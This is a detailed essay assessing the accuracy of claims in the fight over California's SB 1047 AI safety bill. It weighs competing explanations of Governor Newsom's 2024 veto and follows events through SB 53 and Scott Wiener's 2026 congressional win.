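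He also argued that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The draft he was quoting set no minimum cost for fine-tuning (Wiener added one later that month), but it already had a computing threshold. Ramaswamy warned that at least three existing models exceeded that threshold, but he was counting the computation used to train them from scratch. The threshold applied to the additional computation used to fine-tune a model that was already covered, and no ordinary startup could have afforded that much.

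The last part of the answer was wrong. Ramaswamy wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because the definition of a derivative had no threshold. But the duties fell on developers, and producing a derivative did not by itself make someone a developer. Brookings concluded that a16z had misconstrued the definition of a derivative.

Opponents were thus wrong that small companies would have had to comply, but their claim that these companies would have suffered indirectly was a prediction. Startups build on other companies' models, and Ramaswamy noted that they could lose access if a court ordered one shut down. Big developers might also have released fewer models openly. Neither side had much evidence about how often this would happen.

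### Where Wiener overstated his case

Wiener also made mistakes in his July letter, which Hashim and Lovely relied on without noting them. He told the two firms that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The bill at that point allowed the state to act before any harm. Anthropic objected to that power three weeks later, and Wiener largely gave it up in August.

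Wiener also said that companies could not escape the bill by leaving California, because it applied to any developer doing business there. a16z replied that the bill contained no such condition, and that courts presume a state's laws do not apply outside its borders. The bill's final definition of a developer does not mention doing business in the state. Wiener may still have been right about how courts would have applied the law to a company selling to Californians, but he presented this legal argument as a provision of the bill.

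Ramaswamy argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened commerce between states, but also that developers could avoid its burdens by moving to another state. His constitutional argument was weaker if developers could easily leave.

### Who helped to write the bill

In another statement, a16z said that the bill's drafters had worked without "serious collaboration from AI's expert developers, investors or researchers". Hashim and Lovely answered that Dan Hendrycks, who had developed some of the leading tests of AI systems, had contributed to the bill. This disproves the idea that no expert was involved, but Hendrycks was also one of the bill's chief advocates, and critics could reasonably ask who else had shaped it.

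Wiener had published an outline in September 2023, five months before introducing the bill. He said his team had held hundreds of conversations with founders, large companies, academics and open-source developers, and that Y Combinator was among the first organisations he had contacted. Midha said that founders and investors felt "blindsided". That may well have been true of many people who had not followed the outline, but it does not show that Wiener failed to consult.

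Hashim and Lovely also cited the support of "over a hundred AI researchers" at four leading companies. They seem to have meant the September statement, which was signed by current and former employees, not all of them researchers. The signatories' support for the finished bill also does not show that they helped to write it.

### Guidance that did not exist

On 7 August Lofgren (2024), a Californian and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener opposing the bill. She said it required companies to follow voluntary guidance from industry and the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and that this guidance "does not yet exist". Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, repeated the point in a letter to Newsom on 15 August.

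Hashim and Lovely quoted Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, who called the claim "incorrect on two counts". Gandhi explained in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill did not require companies to follow NIST's guidance, and that NIST had published guidance in July.

The first count was right about the amended bill, which only required developers to consider such guidance. But the April and June drafts required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which was defined to include NIST's. Lofgren's complaint fitted those drafts well. Replying to her on 11 August, Wiener (2024) did not deny that companies would have to follow the guidance. He defended the reference to NIST as a way for the bill to keep up with the science. The eight members sent their letter before the committee voted, on the day it adopted the amendments.

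On the second claim, Wiener was again more careful than his allies. He conceded that NIST had "not yet issued final guidance" but pointed to a detailed July draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models. Lofgren was close to right if she meant that there were no finished standards that could settle whether a company had complied, but wrong if she meant that companies had nothing to consult.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again on 19 August, to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly. They credited Wiener with "great improvements" and did not repeat the claims about compulsory NIST guidance or kill switches. They still opposed the bill, but now for reasons that correcting the text could not address. They argued that AI safety was an unsolved technical problem, that the government would do better to control the physical materials needed for weapons, and that developers in other states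 could still publish open models that Californians would download. They also worried that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms might gain too much influence over the regulator. Hashim and Lovely published a month after this letter but discussed only the earlier one.

### The alleged path from a16z to OpenAI

The article's most ambitious argument was that a16z first made misleading claims, which more reputable people then "laundered" until others cited them as fact. Hashim and Lovely traced the claims from a16z to Li's op-ed and the House members' letter, then to a statement by former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, and finally to OpenAI's letter opposing the bill.

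The later links are documented. By their account, Pelosi approvingly cited both Li and the House members, and OpenAI cited the opposition of Pelosi and the House members as a reason for a veto. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also cited Lofgren's letter in its own letter to Newsom, and Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) pointed to the growing opposition from Pelosi and the congressional delegation. But a group can cite a politician's opposition without repeating her factual errors. The clearest example of an error spreading, which the article does not mention, came two days after Lofgren's first letter, when the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) issued a statement containing a slightly garbled version of her sentence about NIST.

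The links to a16z are inferred. The firm had invested in Li's new AI company, which Li did not disclose in the op-ed. Hashim was right to report the omission in Transformer on 9 August, since readers deserved to know that a critic of the bill had financial backing from its leading opponent. But the investment does not show that a16z supplied her arguments, and many open-source developers shared her fear about the shutdown rule.

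The evidence linking a16z to Lofgren's 7 August letter is a tweet in which Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, made the letter public. Hashim commented then that this was "perhaps suggesting the firm had some involvement in its creation and/or distribution". Casado evidently obtained a copy early, but he could have done so without helping to write it, so Hashim's "perhaps" was appropriate. In the September article, Hashim and Lovely left out both the tweet and the caution. They wrote that a16z was "encouraging senior politicians to badmouth" the bill, without naming anyone the firm had approached.

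Two details count against a16z as the source of the House members' claim. The point about NIST is in neither Midha's interview nor the firm's August letter. Lofgren and Eshoo also said that they had relied on the science committee's own staff, who consulted academics, civil society groups, companies and venture capitalists. a16z could still have influenced them, but as one of many sources. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* repeated a rumour, which it called conspiratorial, that Pelosi wanted to deny Wiener a victory because he might compete with her daughter for her House seat. This is no better proven than a16z's involvement.

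### Whether "lies" was the right word

A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. Hashim and Lovely showed that several statements were false, but offered little evidence about what the speakers believed. Their strongest case for a lie is Midha's claim about proof, because a short sentence in the bill contradicted it and a16z was urging founders to read the bill. He may have known the claim was false, or he may have been careless. Carelessness would be a much weaker defence if a16z had repeated the claim after Wiener corrected it on 1 July, but the article gives no dated example of this, and Ramaswamy did not repeat the claim in August.

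Hashim and Lovely did offer one example from outside the SB 1047 debate. In November 2023, a16z had written to President Biden that the "black box" nature of AI models, meaning that nobody fully understands how they reach their outputs, had been "resolved". A senior interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind called this claim "massively against the scientific consensus", and Casado later retracted it. Hashim and Lovely described the retraction as "confessing the lie", but someone who retracts a statement admits only that it was wrong. Their better point was that Casado still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter timeline months later. That is hard to excuse, and it makes their suspicion of the firm more reasonable.

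Other defenders of the bill chose their words more carefully. Brookings called the false claims "misrepresentations" and acknowledged that the drafting might have confused people. Gandhi described the House members' inaccuracies as "intentional or unintentional". Hashim and Lovely accused the House members of "lies" too, although the members' claim about NIST had matched the bill only two months earlier. By that standard, Wiener's misstatement about when the Attorney General could sue would also count as a lie, though nothing suggests it was deliberate.

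Near the end of the article, they accepted that there was "a reasonable case to be made" against SB 1047 and credited two writers, Timothy Lee and Dean Ball, with criticising it in good faith. They did not describe either writer's arguments.

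## The veto and Hashim's explanation of it, September 2024 to 2026

On 17 September, the day Hashim and Lovely published their investigation, Newsom said he worried about SB 1047's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". Hashim quoted the remark in that week's Transformer briefing as the strongest sign yet that the governor meant to veto the bill. Newsom sounded less decided in an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He described standing backstage at a conference while two AI experts argued about the bill, and wondering whether to sign it. With a bill like this, he said, "it depends on who the last person on the call was". Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before the deadline.

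### The veto message

Newsom (2024) explained the veto in a letter to the state Senate. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous", and that overlooking them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether people used it in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

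Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act alone. But he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. He did not mention open source.

The complaint about small models implies that the bill covered too little, while the complaint about basic functions implies that it covered too much. The two are consistent only as an argument for regulating AI by its use, with strict rules for a model that helps run a power grid and light ones for a model that answers customers' questions. Such rules work reasonably well when an identifiable business chooses the use, but badly for the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because a terrorist designing a weapon will not follow them. Astral Codex Ten made this point by imagining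 al-Qaeda fine-tuning one of Meta's models and asking whether the group would comply with California regulations.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, and said he would have welcomed this advice while there was still time to amend the text. He told a reporter for KQED's *California Blinks* that the governor's office had not engaged with his office as the bill went through the legislature. Newsom did negotiate over some bills. That same weekend he vetoed one requiring human operators in driverless trucks, and wrote that he had offered amendments that the other side did not accept. If his real objection to SB 1047 had been that it neglected small models, he could have asked Wiener to cover them.

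### "Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires"

Hashim published his explanation within days of the veto, in Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. He called the bill "eminently reasonable", because OpenAI, Google and Meta had already promised governments that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and SB 1047 would have made such promises binding. He wrote that the bill had passed easily and had public support, and that its opponents had relied on false claims, which Democratic politicians then repeated. Newsom had suggested that he wanted a more expansive law, which Hashim called "nonsensical" because a broader bill would be even less likely to pass. Hashim concluded that Newsom vetoed the bill because Silicon Valley donors held enormous sway over the Democratic Party, and a governor with presidential ambitions thought it too risky to alienate them.

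He was blunter in his Transformer briefing of 4 October, where he wrote that the point about small models "makes no sense, and is very clearly not why he vetoed the bill". Several of the reactions he collected support him. Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, noted that Wiener had exempted small models to exempt small companies, and that Newsom was now calling the exemption a fault. Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate", which would be odd if he had vetoed the bill for being too easy on small developers. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, however, took Newsom at his word and warned the bill's opponents that they would regret rejecting a narrow approach if Newsom returned with one that covered every model.

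Hashim's summary of the veto message was selective. In the opinion piece he addressed only Newsom's wish for a broader law, and ignored his objection to strict rules for low-risk uses and his request for better evidence. Hashim did mention regulation by use in the briefing, where he correctly replied, in one sentence, that it would deal poorly with catastrophic risks.

The larger gap in Hashim's argument is that showing a politician's stated reason to be false does not reveal the true one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, was as scathing as Hashim about the veto message but listed three possible motives for the veto. Newsom might have been worried about the bill's effect on industry and innovation, the industry might have lobbied him successfully, or he might have been thinking of the presidency. Hashim argued for the last two and never considered the first. But Newsom might have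 sincerely believed that the bill would damage California's most important industry and still preferred to tell voters that it did not protect them well enough.

### Access and influence

Hashim's most direct link between the opponents and Newsom was Jason Kinney, a "Newsom confidant" whom, he wrote, a16z had hired as a lobbyist. Kinney co-founded the lobbying firm Axiom Advisors in 2019, according to Capitol Weekly. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom's friendship with lobbyist who threw French Laundry party brings questions* (2020) reported that his firm's website had advertised Kinney's "nearly 14 years" of advising Newsom. The line disappeared days after the governor drew national criticism for attending Kinney's birthday dinner during the pandemic. It is not known what, if anything, Kinney told Newsom about SB 1047.

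Ron Conway, an early investor in many technology companies, was among the executives and investors who each gave more than $100,000 to Governor Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall attempt, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. Hashim wrote that Conway had reportedly fought hard against the bill and had apparently threatened to ruin Wiener's career. In a profile of Conway, *Capitol Weekly* described him as someone Newsom listens to "on all things tech" but said it did not know what effect he might have on particular bills.

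Hashim also pointed out that Conway owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. It is hard to infer Conway's motives from these stakes, since Anthropic had told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The evidence about Google bears less directly on the veto. Hashim called the company a major donor to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, three of the House members who opposed the bill. American companies may not give money directly to candidates for Congress, so this must mean donations from Google's employees and its political action committee. The donations might help to explain why the three opposed the bill, but none of them had a vote on it. They would explain the veto only if the House members had persuaded Newsom. According to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, a news report that the blogger meetrajeshwar reposted in October 2024, Lofgren personally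 urged state legislators to reject the bill before a key vote, but they passed it.

In September 2024, Hashim relayed a figure from the news site Pluribus News that opponents had spent more than $5 million on lobbying, which made this "one of, if not the most expensive influence campaign of the year". Any such total is uncertain, because companies lobbying in California disclose which bills they worked on but not how much they spent on each. For instance, Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024, but that covered SB 1047 and dozens of other policies.

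The claim about the year's most expensive campaign also looks doubtful in hindsight. Google alone spent $10.7 million on lobbying from July to September, a quarterly record for the company in the state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). LAist connected the surge to a fight separate from SB 1047, over whether Google would have to pay news outlets for their content.

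Much of the pressure was public. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) wrote to Newsom on 12 September asking for a veto, and Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song with the line "veto the chains that hold us down", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. A Senate tally cited in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* showed more than three opponents for every supporter. This shows how badly the industry wanted a veto, but it is much weaker evidence of why Newsom issued one.

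Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, said in the report reposted by meetrajeshwar that angering technology donors would be "a scary thing" for anyone planning a presidential run in the next four to eight years. That is plausible, but KQED's reporter observed that Newsom's ambitions were presumably on hold, as Kamala Harris was then the Democratic nominee. Hashim also thought that voters strongly favoured regulation, so ambition gave Newsom a reason to sign as well. Ambition explains the veto only if he cared more about donors than voters, or doubted that voters would remember.

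Hashim showed that the bill's opponents had excellent access to Newsom and that Newsom had reasons to keep them happy, but not that they changed his mind. Newsom also didn't always side with the industry. That year he signed a bill restricting "addictive feeds" for children, even though Chamber of Progress and NetChoice had both opposed it.

### Other explanations

Some explanations of the veto do not involve donors. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, pointed out that the technology industry causes the biggest swings in California's income tax revenue, and called Newsom "actually quite risk-averse". Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, similarly suggested to KQED that a veto may have seemed the safer choice, because few people in Sacramento could predict how the bill would affect the industry and so many companies were calling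 the bill dangerous.

Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, had predicted the veto on similar grounds while the bill was still on Newsom's desk, saying that the governor saw technology as a "crown jewel" of the state's economy. Newsom himself told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, in September that signing the wrong bills over a few years could have "a profound impact on our competitive strength". Benioff is also the godfather of Newsom's oldest child. Newsom has spent decades among technology executives, so his economic judgement is hard to separate from his loyalties, and Hashim's and Kovacevich's explanations may partly describe the same thing.

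Dean Ball, one of the two critics Hashim and Lovely had credited with good faith, thought Newsom was wise to veto a "sweeping bill" that was "biting off more than it could chew". Mowshowitz wrote that Ball was the only person he had seen accept even part of the veto message as sincere. Ball was mainly judging the bill, but his view would also explain the veto if Newsom shared it. It can be tested because Ball also proposed breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections or transparency requirements, and predicted that a serious effort on any one of them would produce something sensible.

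Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, celebrated the veto as a rescue of open-source AI. Ng (2024) argued in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that Wiener had made the basic mistake of regulating a technology rather than its applications, and that the law would have been confusing and costly without making anyone safer. The best evidence that concern about open source influenced Newsom is his remark on the subject on 17 September. He may have left it out of the veto message because it conflicted with asking for rules on smaller models.

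Ng also thanked the people he considered responsible for the victory, including Casado, for organising the AI community; Fei-Fei Li and her Stanford institute, who had "connected with politicians"; and a16z's co-founder Marc Andreessen. Ng credited much the same campaign that Hashim blamed, but they disagreed over whether it had won by argument or by pressure.

The account on Astral Codex Ten, based on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, is close to Hashim's but ranks the opponents differently. It describes a16z as the loudest opponent but perhaps not the most politically influential, and ranks Conway first because he gave $200,000 to fight the recall and helped organise the industry against it. The technology investors had been building up political favours for decades, while the AI safety movement had barely begun. This explains how the bill could pass both houses comfortably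 and then be vetoed by Newsom. But the sources were on the losing side, and the post infers from Newsom's political debt that the veto was repayment. Its author also admitted not fully understanding why Conway cared so much about the bill.

### SB 53 and Hashim's forecasts

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would help him design better safeguards: Li, the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Li's inclusion annoyed supporters of SB 1047. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, one of the bill's sponsors, said the choice made her "skeptical that that's going to result in anything meaningful".

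The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, and Wiener put those recommendations into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The Attorney General can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 drops SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. It also drops the provision holding companies liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models, which Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* called the earlier bill's most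 controversial. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before the final votes.

SB 53 resembles what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, including the 15-day reporting deadline, but it lacks the shared liability that was supposed to make companies take their own plans seriously. In one respect it is tougher than the bill Newsom vetoed. The amended SB 1047 would have let the state fine a developer only after harm or an imminent threat, whereas SB 53 lets it fine a developer for failing to publish a plan or for lying about it.

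In his opinion piece, Hashim had called SB 1047 "the only viable path to AI regulation in the near term". He was wrong if a year counts as the near term. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that New York's legislature had also passed a bill by then, covering companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train advanced models. His forecast holds up better if he meant regulation as strong as SB 1047. Transformer noted in September 2025 that catching a company breaking its own safety rules under SB 53 would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. He was also right that a broader bill had little chance, as the new law Newsom accepted was weaker than SB 1047.

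SB 53 is also the best available test of why Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He signed it even though it applies to large developers and does not regulate AI by use, the same two features he had complained about a year earlier. This strongly supports Hashim's view that the complaint about small models was not the real reason for the veto. Newsom's request for evidence looks more sincere, since he commissioned a report and then signed a bill based on it.

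Later events fit the donor explanation less well. Newsom still needed the industry's money in 2025. Transformer reported that Conway was said to be helping to fund his redistricting campaign, and quoted Jim Steyer, the founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, on the governor and technology money: "That's really the equation." The industry lobbied against SB 53 too, but Newsom signed it. Hashim could fairly reply that donors had less to fear from this bill, since its opponents mostly complained in private and Anthropic had endorsed it. But that would mean the contents of the bill mattered a great deal, which was Ball's point. Two of the three measures Ball had suggested, transparency and whistleblower protections, became law. He had also told Transformer that he was about 75 per cent confident Newsom would sign by the end of September, and Newsom signed on the 29th.

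### What Hashim wrote later, and Wiener's election

When Newsom signed SB 53, Hashim wrote in Transformer's *OpenAI's descent into slop* that companies had done their best to water it down but that it was still "a meaningful step". He also thought it showed that AI safety campaigners "can get things done" when it matters. He had been much more pessimistic the year before, when he wrote that "the people lost the fight". He did not revisit why Newsom had vetoed SB 1047.

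Three weeks later, Wiener announced that he was running for Pelosi's seat in Congress. In Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, Hashim wrote that Wiener was known for his "unsuccessful SB 1047 push" and his "big comeback with SB 53". Hashim thought the campaign would test whether promoting AI safety was "a way to get crushed by tech company money" or a way to attract grassroots support.

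Pelosi decided to retire and backed Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor. Wiener finished ahead of Chan in the June 2026 primary (Barmann, 2026, *Wiener and Chan Look Likely to Be Headed to November Ballot*). Both advanced to the general election because California's top two primary candidates do so regardless of party. Wiener won in November (CBS News, 2026, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*), and Chan conceded on November 4 (Torrez and Seldon, 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*).

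Pelosi's choice of Chan does not quite fit the rumour that she had opposed SB 1047 to keep the seat for her daughter, although she may still have wanted to stop Wiener. The election was also a weak test of Hashim's question, because most of the money was on Wiener's side. Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, found at least $18 million spent supporting Wiener and $5 million supporting Chan. A well-known state senator with that advantage might have won whatever he thought about AI. But if Conway did threaten in 2024 to ruin Wiener's career, he failed.
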